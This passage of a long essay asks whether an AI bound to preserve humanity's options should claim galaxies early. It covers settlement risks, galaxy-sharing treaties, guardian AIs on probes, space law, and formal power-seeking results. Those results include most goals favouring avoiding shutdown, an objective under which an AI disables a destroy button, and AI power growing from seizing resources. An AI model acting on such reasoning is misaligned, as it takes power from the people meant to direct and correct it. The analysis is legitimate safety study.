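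Torres concludes that humanity should delay settlement for as long as it can. In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), the philosopher John Danaher explains that Torres wants people to choose the course with the least bad worst outcome, and that a catastrophic war is the worst outcome of settlement. Danaher reads the argument as showing only that settlers couldn't rule out such a war, not that one is likely. He also thinks isolation would reduce conflict. People fight over scarce resources when a rival could take them, and colonies 200 light years apart would have little reason to care what the others were doing. By that reasoning, a crowded Earth may be more dangerous than a set of distant colonies.

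Ćirković makes a similar case in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres. Invaders would have to bring everything with them across light years, while defenders could draw on the resources of a whole planetary system. Desperate defenders could also destroy whatever the invaders had come to steal. Billions of undefended stars would be easier targets. Torres also considers weapons that could destroy entire galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take the energy released by converting the entire mass of more than 3,000 stars like the Sun. It would also take tens of millions of years or longer, so the victims would have plenty of time to prepare.

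The argument's implications for freedom trouble Ćirković most. People who never leave Earth could also develop new bodies, minds and beliefs, and their enemies would be within easy reach. If such differences lead to war, a government that wanted peace would have to suppress them on Earth as well. He finds this conclusion repugnant, and notes that many of history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity.

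Most of Torres's argument doesn't apply to placeholder probes. Machines that run the same program have no separate cultures and, as long as the program works as intended, pose no threat to one another. But the security dilemma could still arise among the governments that send the probes. A probe able to keep others out of a galaxy could probably also drive them out of one they already held. If Alice's country launched thousands of these probes, Bob's country couldn't tell whether they were meant to guard her share or take his.

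### Spreading suffering

Some writers worry more about what life in a settled universe would be like than about whether humanity would survive. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik (2015) argues that colonization would probably increase total suffering. His first example is the spread of wild animals, for instance by settlers who make other planets habitable. Many wild animals die young from hunger, disease or predators, so a thousand new biospheres could contain a vast amount of pain. Tomasik still advises against opposing settlement, because so many people care about reaching the stars. He recommends working instead to make a spacefaring future better if it comes.

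In *Risks of space colonization*, Kovic (2021) calls colonization humanity's best chance of long-term survival. But he warns that in some cases it could do harm orders of magnitude greater than all the good humanity's future might contain.

Placeholder probes without feelings or passengers would not add to this suffering, and someone who mainly wanted to prevent it might welcome them, because a probe that keeps a galaxy empty also keeps out settlers who would fill it with misery. The risk would come later, when people decided how to use the galaxies the probes were holding. Each galaxy would already contain machines able to build habitats, so a decision to fill it would be quicker to carry out and harder for opponents to stop.

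Staying on Earth doesn't guarantee less suffering either. Ćirković points out that wild animals would go on suffering here and on any other planets that have them. People who never left Earth could do nothing for animals on other planets.

### One reckless settlement

Stone's warning that any independent settlement could start a galaxy-wide disaster applies even if no settlement is hostile to any other. Suppose each of N settlements has the same small, independent chance p of starting such a disaster in any century. The chance that at least one will do so within t centuries is 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt). With 100,000 settlements and a one-in-a-million chance each, that is about 10% after one century, 63% after ten and over 99% after fifty. Stone thinks the most likely culprit would be someone trying to end terrible suffering across a galaxy.

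The formula gives these results only if p is above zero. If the laws of physics rule out a particular disaster, p is zero for every settlement, and adding more settlements does not raise the risk of that disaster. Stone guesses that vacuum decay has a 50% chance of being possible, and that strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact, has a 20% chance. One commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thought that most of the disasters on Stone's list either depend on shaky physics or may be possible to defend against.

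This uncertainty is a good reason to wait. Stone expects advances in particle physics to eventually show whether vacuum decay can happen. A civilization that stayed in one place until then could find out before it had to worry about 100,000 independent settlements.

Stone would ban interstellar travel until people had overcome the physical dangers and worked out how to govern a galaxy. The government would have to spread at least as fast as the settlers and be impossible to overthrow or evade. It would need to know every route to a galaxy-wide disaster or astronomical suffering, observe anyone who might be following one, and have the power to stop them. It would also have to find any emerging alien civilizations and work with them. Stone admits that some of these requirements basically describe God, and that the system sounds authoritarian. Some readers think guardian AIs could travel with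 the settlers and do the job.

Another commenter on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argued that if probes flew apart at close to the speed of light, no disaster could reach all of them. Speed alone would not protect them from vacuum decay, because if space weren't expanding, a bubble growing at the speed of light would eventually catch any slower ship. The expansion of space could keep some probes permanently out of the bubble's reach, but only once they were extremely far away.

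Stone's concern about independent settlements doesn't rule out placeholders. Stone suggests that instead of settling the galaxy, civilization could grow in virtual worlds and use the physical universe only to gather resources. Machines could gather those resources without creating independent societies. N in the formula is the number of groups that make their own decisions, so a million probes running one reliable program are closer to one settlement than to a million.

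But the probes would all share any fault in that program. Stone's list of threats also includes self-replicating machines, with a 75% chance that they could destroy a galactic civilization. With placeholders, humanity would avoid many small, independent risks, but one mistake, or one thief who gained control of the program, could affect every galaxy the probes had reached.

### The option of never expanding

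People who accept some of these arguments may want humanity never to expand. The mandate is supposed to protect that choice too, but the first launch would end it, even if humanity later ordered the probes to stop. How much these people would lose depends on why they oppose expansion. Someone persuaded by Torres, who fears independent colonies, might accept placeholders that are never ordered to build any. For someone who fears self-replicating machines, the launch would send those machines toward billions of galaxies. Someone who believes humanity has no right to the rest of the universe would consider the launch itself wrong.

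Stone doubts that the first interstellar mission would be the point of no return. The crew of an early ship would probably not hurry on to the next star, and people in a faster ship could catch up and invite them to accept a common system of government. Even this might fail if the settlers could easily defend their new home. The AI's plan would be much harder to correct, because no later ship could travel much faster than a probe moving at 99% of the speed of light. A radio signal could overtake the probe, but the probe coasts inert for millions of years and might not receive the message until it reached its destination.

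Staying put forever would close options as well. Torres accepts that humanity will eventually have to leave Earth, because the Sun will make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years. Ćirković adds that if humans give up expansion, they leave the universe to any other intelligent species that wants it. He thinks it would be strange to stake humanity's long-term future on no such species existing.

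These are strong reasons against a permanent ban, but they are much weaker against a pause of a few decades or centuries. An AI that decided humanity must never expand would be choosing a future on its behalf, which the mandate forbids. The AI could keep both choices open by delaying its own launch while people decide, and relatively few galaxies would be lost. That would no longer work if a rival were about to launch, because the option of leaving the universe untouched would disappear whether or not the AI acted. The AI would then have to judge whether humanity would have more choices left with its own probes out there or with the rival's.

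## The case for agreeing on rules and shares first

The only known rivals for cosmic resources are other people, and people can make agreements. They could settle who may claim what before anyone leaves the solar system, then put guards aboard the probes to enforce the terms. An AI that took this view of its mandate would first help governments negotiate, and would leave Mercury alone until they had finished.

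An agreement also closes some options, because dividing up the galaxies is itself a decision about the future. How many it closes depends on how much the parties settle at once and whether later generations can change the terms.

### Two galaxies each

The most developed scheme of this kind is *AI 2040*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China regulate AI together and hold back superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the superintelligent systems would then help human governments plan an expansion to the stars. The team moved this material out of the main text and into an epilogue and a supplement because they worried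 that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange to read about the type of auction used to allocate galaxies.

Under the scheme, everyone would receive a tradable share of the reachable universe. One reader of *AI 2040* put the average share at one ten-billionth, or two galaxies per person by Ord's count. Owners could do what they liked with their galaxies as long as they obeyed a few universal bans, such as those on slavery and torture.

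Dividing resources into individually owned shares suits people who disagree. Christiano's Alice could fill her galaxies with cities while Bob left his dark, and neither would have to persuade the other. But the scheme gives up options that people can exercise only together. Once billions of people each own a piece of the universe, any one of them could launch a probe and end the possibility of leaving all of it untouched. And if the first division covered everything, people born later would have only what the first owners left them. As a partial remedy, the supplement considers handing out a tenth of the resources immediately, another tenth after a century, another after a millennium, and so on.

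The planners give their plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario. The essay *On owning galaxies* rejects the scheme's premise that property rights would survive the arrival of superintelligence, and attributes that belief to a lack of imagination. The objection is serious because a share in a distant galaxy is worth something only if whoever can physically take the galaxy respects the share. A division on paper therefore needs an enforcer.

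### Whether the shares would stay equal

Critics also object that the scheme would make present inequality permanent. If people can trade galaxies for money, houses and company shares, those who are rich when the trading starts can buy up most of the universe. The scenario accepts this outcome on the grounds that even the poorest would be rich by today's standards. One critic replied that lifespans, not just luxuries, would be at stake. Energy could keep a digital mind running, so the owner of a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one.

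The same critic compared the plan to the privatization of Soviet industry, when ordinary Russians received vouchers for shares in state companies and sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. The critic proposes banning sales altogether, along with long leases and loans secured on a galaxy, much as the law forbids people to sell themselves into slavery. The supplement suggests only a waiting period before people may sell, and calls even that somewhat paternalistic.

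UmamiCuboid, another commenter, doubted that most people would sell their galaxies. Even those with little interest in space might want a high price, and there might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Others would keep theirs for personal reasons, such as hoping that new forms of life there would worship them.

The scenario's economics partly support this doubt. Astral Codex Ten reports that every citizen would receive a yearly dividend worth $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million by 2035. Many Russians sold their vouchers because they needed the money, and people with that much income would not need to. They might still sell through ignorance, since nobody knows what a galaxy is worth. A waiting period would help, and it would do little harm if the galaxies were going to stay empty for some time anyway.

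In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib worry much less about who owns what at the start. Rockefeller and Carnegie took enormous early leads in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its market today. Trade moves resources to whoever values them most, and an owner who hoards a resource gives everyone else a reason to invent a substitute. Goldstein and Salib think common ownership would weaken people's incentive to put resources to use, while very small holdings would slow deals and let a few owners hold out for more. They prefer clearly defined, medium-sized holdings, even if whoever seized each one first got to keep it.

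Goldstein and Salib's examples are less reassuring when the property is a galaxy. Standard Oil lost its position partly because a government broke it up, but a holder with sole control of a distant galaxy might answer to no government. Other fuels replaced oil for some uses, but energy itself has no substitute. Markets also respond only to people who can pay, which excludes those not yet born. Goldstein and Salib may well be right about the size of the bundles for ordinary economic growth, but the staged release in the supplement is better for keeping options open for later generations.

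### Whether banning slavery and torture is enough

The universal prohibitions are the only limit on what an owner may do with a galaxy, so a great deal depends on them. UmamiCuboid didn't want to hand large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists or other fanatics. A defender of the plan pointed to the bans on slavery and torture, and suggested that a right to leave might be added. UmamiCuboid answered that such laws are "nowhere near sufficient" and not well defined, and that even if they worked, the universe would lose whatever better things could have existed in those galaxies.

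The supplement acknowledges part of the difficulty. It predicts that even a superintelligence would need to think hard about exactly what counts as torture or slavery, and it lists open questions such as which experiences count as negative. Suppose an owner creates a million digital minds that are designed to enjoy serving her, feel no pain, and never ask to leave. The people who wrote the treaty would have had to decide whether a ban on slavery covers them.

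In the discussion of *AI 2040*, the defender replied that after centuries of religious war, agreeing to live and let live worked better than most other deals people had tried. The defender also argued that fanatical settlers would be unlikely to keep the same beliefs for more than a few thousand years. Wei Dai asked what would stop the settlers from telling their AI systems to keep them faithful. He argued that some believers will do this as soon as it is possible, and others will copy them to prove their own loyalty. The defender expected this to affect only a small share of the universe.

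Wei Dai's point is serious for anyone who wants to keep options open, because they usually hope that people who start with bad values can later change them. A rule against brainwashing might help, but the defender conceded that it would be harder to write than a ban on torture. Another commenter asked why the negotiators wouldn't use their AI advisers to settle moral philosophy before dividing the universe. One of the planners largely agreed, and said that by then people should mostly be handing such questions to the AIs. He also wished the team had thought more carefully about how hard it would be to build AI systems that are good at philosophy. UmamiCuboid would also hand over to an aligned superintelligence, but thought this less politically feasible because governments would probably demand that living people be promised some share.

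### A guardian on every probe

The supplement briefly mentions that requiring every probe to carry a guardian AI could enforce the owners' rights. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea. The title comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government whose only functions are to protect property, enforce contracts and defend its people against attack.

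Forethought wants to prevent violations on the spot, because punishing them afterwards, as ordinary law enforcement does, would fail between galaxies. Neighbours might learn of a conquest millions of years late and would have little reason to spend resources on a response. Space may also turn out to be defence-dominant, meaning that holding a place takes far fewer resources than capturing it. Colonies would then be fairly safe from invasion, but a reckless colony could still start one of Stone's galaxy-wide disasters, or create suffering on a vast scale behind defences that nobody could break. Colonies might also waste resources by racing to claim more.

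The scheme would work as follows:

1. Every probe that leaves the solar system carries a superintelligent guardian.
2. When the probe founds a colony, the guardian keeps enough power to defeat anyone there. It watches the growth of industry and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its goals or can't interfere with it.
3. It enforces a short universal code. Nobody may violate others' property rights, destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. To check this, the guardian or a delegate it trusts would probably have to audit how colonists use computers and other resources.
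4. It lets further probes leave only if they carry a copy of the guardian and obey any rules against racing.
5. It accepts changes to the code from legitimate authorities. If everyone voted for a new prohibition, or a scientist discovered a new way to destroy the universe, all the guardians would receive the update.

Guardians might also enforce contracts. In the essay's example, Earl on Earth agrees to devote some resources to hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible), and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl won't find out for two million years, and he will have kept his side of the bargain all that time. A guardian in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and make him keep the agreement. It might also collect taxes for shared projects, though the essay suggests this more tentatively.

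The first rule is stricter than it has to be. A very slow probe, or one that can't copy itself, poses little threat, as Forethought acknowledges in a footnote. Guardians only need to be in place before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for resources or set off a galaxy-wide disaster, but nobody knows how advanced such a probe would have to be. Sending guardians afterwards might not work, since the colonists could outrun or overpower them.

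The proposal may therefore require a delay, so that people have time to reflect on the code and design a guardian that follows it. Forethought adds that it may be better to wait until technology has advanced about as far as it can, because people will then know much better which disasters the guardians need to prevent. For the next few decades, then, an AI following this plan would behave much like one that had decided to wait, but at launch the colonists would leave under permanent supervision.

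Updating the rules could be harder than the scheme suggests. Forethought notes that the expansion of space will eventually stop messages from Earth from reaching distant colonies. By Ord's figures, even if probes travel at the speed of light, colonists in about nine-tenths of the reachable galaxies could never get a vote back to Earth, so only people fairly close to Earth would decide on updates. Forethought expects science to have advanced so far before the launch that updates about new dangers won't be necessary. That may be true of physics, but it's less plausible for morality, where people keep finding that their ancestors were wrong.

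### What the guardians would cost

Forethought concedes that the proposal would be a lock-in, an arrangement that lasts indefinitely and nobody can practically reverse. If the code is too broad or too hard to amend, it could stop moral and social progress everywhere at once. If it is too narrow, it would leave loopholes, and if it is too easy to amend, rogue groups could rewrite it. Forethought defends the plan as perhaps the least lock-in that would prevent catastrophe. The alternatives it mentions are far more drastic, such as a single AI in each star system making all the important decisions, or a wave of machines converting everything into pleasure.

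If all the guardians are identical, they share every fault, and a faulty guardian would have overwhelming power over its colony. Engineers could reduce this danger by building several different designs that enforce the same code. But each new design is another chance to make a mistake, and a single colony that escapes control might be able to destroy the rest. If each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using only one design creates a 1% chance that every guardian fails. With 100 independent designs, most colonies would almost certainly have sound guardians, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 63%. Variety therefore protects better against guardians that become tyrants, because the damage stays in their own colonies, but it increases the risk of something like vacuum decay, which a single failure could start. Forethought cites an estimate by Damon Binder that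 there is about a 25% chance that someone with the most advanced technology could trigger vacuum decay deliberately.

Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all colonies and the whole future, to be far below one. Ord's lower estimate for the reachable universe is 10^21 stars. With a guardian at each star, the average chance that a guardian ever fails would have to be far below one in 10^21. Backups and error correction might achieve that for random breakdowns, but they don't help if the designers have misunderstood something. With even a one-in-a-million chance that a shared flaw disables every guardian, the expected number of failures is 10^15. A more sensible target would limit the probability of any catastrophic failure, and people would have to decide what probability they could accept.

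Surveillance is the other drawback that Forethought concedes. The guardians would have to notice anyone building a superweapon, preparing a launch or trying to disable them, which might mean monitoring every large factory in each star system. Some people would find such a future worse, whatever the guardians prevented. Forethought suggests keeping enforcement narrow and varying its strictness, so that a few people might get away with dodging a tax but nobody could work on vacuum decay. The guardians could also switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies too far apart for a disaster in one to reach another. Colonists would then be free, but nobody would be left to stop those who wanted to create suffering.

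Forethought doesn't think anyone should trust a present-day government with this kind of power, because officials could use the same tools to find political dissidents. It expects that engineers will eventually be able to build AI systems with precisely limited tasks and prove that the limits hold. If such strong guarantees turn out to be impossible, Forethought "would probably oppose it".

No such guarantee exists today, so the condition rules out an early launch under guard. It also applies to an AI that wants to claim galaxies now and hold them until people decide, because that AI would send machines with comparable power over distant places after spending less time checking them.

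A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* suggested that governments could first increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and repeat, rather than give each person a ten-billionth of the universe at once. The reader estimated that about seven further steps would bring people to their share of the Sun's energy without anyone leaving the solar system. These experiments would give the designers evidence that reflection alone can't provide, and people could still correct their mistakes.

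### A slice of every ship

Alice and Bob could also share every probe instead of dividing up space. Each would own a share of the probe and of whatever it reached, and each would put aboard a delegate they trusted, presumably an AI. The delegates would jointly hold the galaxy they reached until Alice and Bob sent instructions.

Neither side would then gain by arriving first, because both would share whatever any probe reached. They wouldn't have to agree on which galaxies were worth more, and if a probe hit a speck of dust, they would share the loss. Bob's delegate could also watch Alice's. Bob would need to trust only his own delegate, provided it was strong enough to block a takeover, whereas the guardian scheme requires him to trust one design for everyone.

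Sharing works badly for goals that need a whole galaxy. If Bob wants some galaxies to stay completely dark, half of each one is no use to him when Alice has filled the other half with cities. They could trade so that each got whole galaxies, but their delegates would need the authority to make the exchange. A small probe also might not be able to carry a delegate for each of eight billion owners. Groups would probably have to share one, and people who disagreed with their group would still have no delegate to represent their wishes.

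### One eighth of the solar system

Another kind of rule limits total use and leaves ownership for later. In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, Elvis and Milligan (2018) propose that humanity use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material for as long as its economy grows exponentially, and leave the rest as wilderness. The limit applies to all generations combined. It covers planets, moons, asteroids and comets but not the Sun, and perhaps not Jupiter, whose gravity may make its material too hard to extract.

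Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth because an economy that has used one eighth of its resources is only three doublings from using them all. It reaches a quarter after the first doubling, a half after the second, and everything after the third. If its use of resources grows by a fraction g each year, the doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g). At 3.5%, roughly the annual growth rate of iron use since the Industrial Revolution began, the doubling time is about 20 years. They calculate that a space economy growing at this rate would reach the one-eighth mark after 400 years. People would then have only 60 years to stop needing new material.

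| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Time from one eighth to exhaustion |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 105 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 60 years |
| 5% | 14 years | 42 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 22 years |

An even lower limit would give more warning, but small errors in the estimated growth rate add up over many doublings, and people might dismiss the alarm as premature. Elvis and Milligan would set the rule aside if humanity reached a stable economy or found a reliable way to stop growing at will. They want governments to adopt the rule soon, because it will be much harder to pass once companies depend on the resources it protects.

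The economy in *AI 2040* would break these assumptions. Astral Codex Ten describes double- and even triple-digit annual growth there. If the use of raw materials doubled every year, people would have three years between the warning and exhaustion, hardly enough time to negotiate anything. The governments in that scenario do agree to restrict growth, but with so little time, they would have to do so before reaching the mark.

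The rule protects most of the solar system for later generations, but it would not stop the AI's original plan. Mercury has about 3% of the combined mass of the four inner planets, so machines could use up all of it and stay well within the limit. But Elvis and Milligan say that some places may deserve stronger protection, and that the principle gives nobody a right to consume an eighth of each object. They also treat the solar system as closed, because they see no practical way to travel between stars in the foreseeable future. A rule meant to keep the galaxies available would have to limit launches as well as mining.

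### What the law says in 2026

The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, already forbids any nation to appropriate outer space or a celestial body, whether by declaring sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space. A country whose AI had surrounded a distant star with probes would therefore have no legal title to the star.

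The law on extracted material is much more permissive. A 2015 US law lets American citizens and companies own, use and sell the resources they extract in space, though it disclaims any US sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. The more than 40 countries that have signed the Artemis Accords agree that extracting resources is not in itself national appropriation.

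The distinction makes sense when a mining company takes a few tonnes from an asteroid, but not when a company takes all of Mercury. The statute sets no limit on the amount, so an American company could dismantle the planet and own every piece without ever claiming to own Mercury. Other governments would surely object that this amounted to appropriation, but no court has had to decide when extraction becomes appropriation.

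Attempts to write fuller rules have made little progress. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* recounts that the Moon Agreement of 1979 would have placed demanding conditions on the use of natural resources, but the biggest space powers never joined. China and Russia have announced a lunar research programme with its own framework, which in effect rivals the Artemis Accords. A United Nations working group is slowly discussing resource extraction. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) describes a long American push to deregulate space, at odds with the older principle that space is "the province of all mankind".

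80,000 Hours suggests that governments might find it easier to agree about distant stars than about asteroids. No nation can count on surviving for thousands of years, so each has little to lose by being generous about the far future, and a generous vote is an easy way to show goodwill. 80,000 Hours acknowledges in its profile that experience may not support this. The argument also depends on the stars staying out of reach. Once a government believes its AI could launch spacecraft towards them within a decade, it has an immediate interest in claiming them, which is a reason to negotiate before any government believes that.

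### Whether a rule can reserve what nobody occupies

People have agreed to divide land they had barely seen. Columbus returned from the Americas in March 1493, and within 15 months, according to *Carving up the future*, Spain and Portugal had negotiated a treaty to divide the new lands. They had no maps, only accounts of one voyage to the Caribbean. The line they agreed on is the reason Brazilians speak Portuguese today. But England, France and the Netherlands had never agreed to it, and they founded colonies on the Spanish side. The people who already lived there had no say. The treaty bound only Spain and Portugal, and even they went on to occupy what they had claimed.

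A treaty about galaxies would be much easier to enforce than that one. Spain couldn't watch every harbour in Europe, but everyone who could launch a probe today lives in one solar system, and a fast launch needs equipment that inspectors could find. As long as that remains true, governments can protect every galaxy from human claimants by controlling departures, without sending anything there. Restrictions with expiry dates or conditions, like those MacAskill proposes, would be enough, and later generations could still change their minds.

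A ban on launches would protect distant galaxies from human rivals only until the first probe got away. A probe launched in secret, or by a country that had left the treaty, would be beyond the reach of inspectors, and the remaining parties might have to send guardians after it or give up the galaxies it was heading for. The Outer Space Treaty lets any member withdraw with a year's notice, so a serious ban would need stronger terms and some means of enforcing them on Earth. A rule can therefore replace occupation as a safeguard against human rivals while they are all still here, but it cannot stop another civilization from taking galaxies or the expansion of space from carrying them out of reach.

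## What keeping options open means, and when it favours claiming

An AI with the mandate would have to decide whether a ban on launches protects humanity's options or slowly closes them, and the answer depends on how it measures options. If it counts possible futures, or averages over many goals, it will favour claiming resources early, even if the holder never listens to anyone again. If it measures what people themselves could still bring about, it will favour claiming only when people can direct the holder.

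### Counting possible futures

Suppose a holder can settle each galaxy it holds or leave it dark. With n galaxies it can produce 2^n patterns, so each new galaxy doubles the number of possible futures. At Ord's rate of three galaxies lost per year, each year of waiting cuts that number to an eighth. An AI that measured options this way would consider even a short delay disastrous.

Researchers who study artificial agents use a similar measure called empowerment, which is the most information an agent's actions can carry about what it will later observe. In a predictable world with a finite number of states, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. If an agent could put each of ten galaxies into either of two states, it could reach 2^10 combinations, so its empowerment would be ten bits.

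Neither number depends on who chooses the pattern. If the AI took every galaxy and then ignored humanity, all 2^n patterns would still be possible, but the AI alone would choose one. The count also gives equal weight to a future that billions of people long for and one that nobody wants.

### Averaging over many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They model the world as a finite set of states, with a choice of actions in each. A goal is a reward function R, which gives every state a number. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and V*(s, γ) is the highest total that an agent starting in state s can get. The agent's power is an average over many possible reward functions:

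POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't change the state it is already in. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

In a simple case, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle permanently in either of two states has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. A very patient agent that can settle in any of k such states has a POWER of k/(k + 1).

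By that arithmetic, a holder with ten galaxies and 1,024 possible patterns already has a POWER of 0.999, and the other 20 billion galaxies could add less than 0.001. More galaxies always help, but how much depends on which goals are averaged. If rewards grew in proportion to resources, each galaxy would add as much as the one before.

Turner and colleagues proved a theorem about what most goals favour. Suppose an agent must make an irreversible choice between option A, which leads to one lasting state, and option B, which lets it reach either of two. If a goal makes A best, swapping the reward of A's state with the reward of one of B's states makes B best. Every goal that favours A therefore has a partner that favours B, so B is at least as good as A for at least half of all the ways of rearranging the rewards. The same reasoning applies to any irreversible choice where one option contains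 a copy of everything in the other, and more. Being switched off is usually a single lasting state, so most goals favour avoiding it.

"Most" can mean much more than half. In a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli raise the figure to at least three-quarters for a small environment in which shutdown is one of four lasting states. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one goal in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

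Early claiming looks like the right-hand road, because it destroys one lasting state, the untouched universe, and opens a vast number of others. But the theorem covers agents that act optimally in a finite world they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, and they don't yet know when seeking POWER takes power from others. They also note that designers try to choose good goals, so giving every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight doesn't predict which goals a real system will have. The position with the most POWER also isn't always the best one to aim for. In one of their examples, a move leads to a POWER of 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is best for only a third of goals.

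Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent's real goals can include reasons not to take something useful. Money would help with many of his aims, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI might likewise find galaxies useful for nearly all its goals and still refuse to take them.

Thorstad also shows that the result depends heavily on how one divides the world into states. He replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, each something like counting sheep. An AI can move around the network but never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. A sensible AI would presumably treat these states as much the same, but then someone has to judge which differences matter, and counting states can't settle that. Someone who loves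 wild galaxies could count every way their stars might drift as a separate future, in which case claiming them might close more options than it opened.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds that we can't always rank an agent's choices by power without knowing something about its final goals. He thinks the tendency to seek power is a better guide to how agents will behave when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. An AI able to reach every galaxy before anyone else might be such an agent.

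The main problem with POWER for the mandate is that it is a property of the agent that acts. An AI's own POWER would rise as it took more galaxies, whether or not it meant to hand them over. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's reply that disempowering people might also close off options for the AI, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. That gives the AI a reason to keep people around, but not to obey them.

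One result weakens the case for haste. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, their POWER differs by at most the range of possible rewards multiplied by (1 − γ), which is almost nothing for a patient agent. The choices that matter are therefore the ones nobody can reverse. If an AI could claim a galaxy today and fully release it tomorrow, or leave it today and claim it tomorrow, it would hardly matter which it did first.

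### What people can still bring about

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure options from the human side. For them, a goal is any condition of the world that a person might want. For each goal g they estimate C_g, the probability that the person will attain it, discounted for delay. The estimate depends on what the person would do and on how the AI would respond. With the setting they find most natural, a person's power in bits is

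I = log₂ Σ C_g²

Someone certain to achieve whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits. The formula squares each probability, so a few reliable choices can be worth more than many doubtful ones.

Suppose that if nobody claims resources early, people could reliably attain any one of 1,000 goals. An early claim would raise the number to 4,000, but people could attain each goal only if the holder of the resources obeyed them, which it would do with probability h. Ignoring delays, the sum of the squared probabilities of success changes from 1,000 to 4,000h², so the claim gives people more power only if h is above one half. If the holder never obeys, people can attain none of the goals, however many resources it holds.

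The measure also allows for human error. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, an AI decides how many items to put on a menu for someone who makes more mistakes as the menu grows. At their preferred setting, it stops adding items once the chance of picking the intended one falls to about half. In another, a person gives the wrong order 10% of the time, and the AI asks for one confirmation before it does something irreversible. The AI would also commit in advance to particular responses, since people can plan better if they know what it will do. An AI that applied the same approach to cosmic resources would ask people at least twice before launching a mission to claim them.

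Heitzig and Potham give more weight to the least powerful when they combine the power of different people. One setting controls how strong this weighting is. When it is set to 2, no increase in the power of three people who start with one bit each can make up for taking the last bit from a fourth. A launch that gave one alliance billions of galaxies and left everyone else with no say would therefore score badly.

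This is much closer to what the mandate asks for, but it has its own problems:

- The formula treats all goals alike, so the loss of an untouched universe counts as the loss of one goal, even if millions of people care about it more than anything else.
- It discounts goals that take longer. At 1% a year, a goal 1,000 years away adds only about two billionths as much to the sum as an immediate one, so designers would need a far lower rate for other galaxies to matter at all.
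- An AI that followed the formula would usually let people pause it, but in most of the cases Heitzig and Potham analyse it would disable a button that destroyed it.
- It might also gain more power for itself than it gave to people.

The analysis so far covers small models on paper. In an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Heitzig and Potham offered only the "cautious assessment" that this kind of objective might be safer than giving an AI a direct goal.

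### The gain from waiting to learn

People who choose later may know more about what they want. Economists measure this advantage as quasi-option value, the gain from delaying an irreversible act until one has learned more. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates it with a forest that its owners could clear for farmland. In simplified numbers, clearing the forest now is worth 170, of which 70 comes this decade and 100 the next. Keeping the forest is worth 20 this decade. Next decade, keeping it is worth 260 if its plants turn out to contain a valuable drug and 20 if they don't, with equal chances.

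If the owners must choose today between clearing the forest and keeping it forever, clearing is worth more, at 170 against 160. But if they wait a decade, they will know about the drug before they choose. They get 20 in the meantime, and then either 260 from keeping the forest or 100 from clearing it, so waiting is worth 200 on average. The quasi-option value is 30, the difference between 200 and the 170 from the better immediate choice. Economists don't all use the same definition. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates the value of learning once the owners have kept the forest (40 in this example) from the net value of keeping it when they expect to learn (30).

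Waiting produces this gain only if the owners are uncertain, can't undo the act and will learn something useful in time. All three conditions plausibly hold for an AI about to launch probes on humanity's behalf. But if people would never change their minds, they would learn nothing about their wishes by waiting, and the AI would gain only what it learned about other things, such as how to build a more reliable holder.

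The gain varies widely. The OECD describes research on Costa Rican forests in which it mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to learn for a year accounted for more than 75% of what the average person would pay.

### Lost galaxies and launched probes

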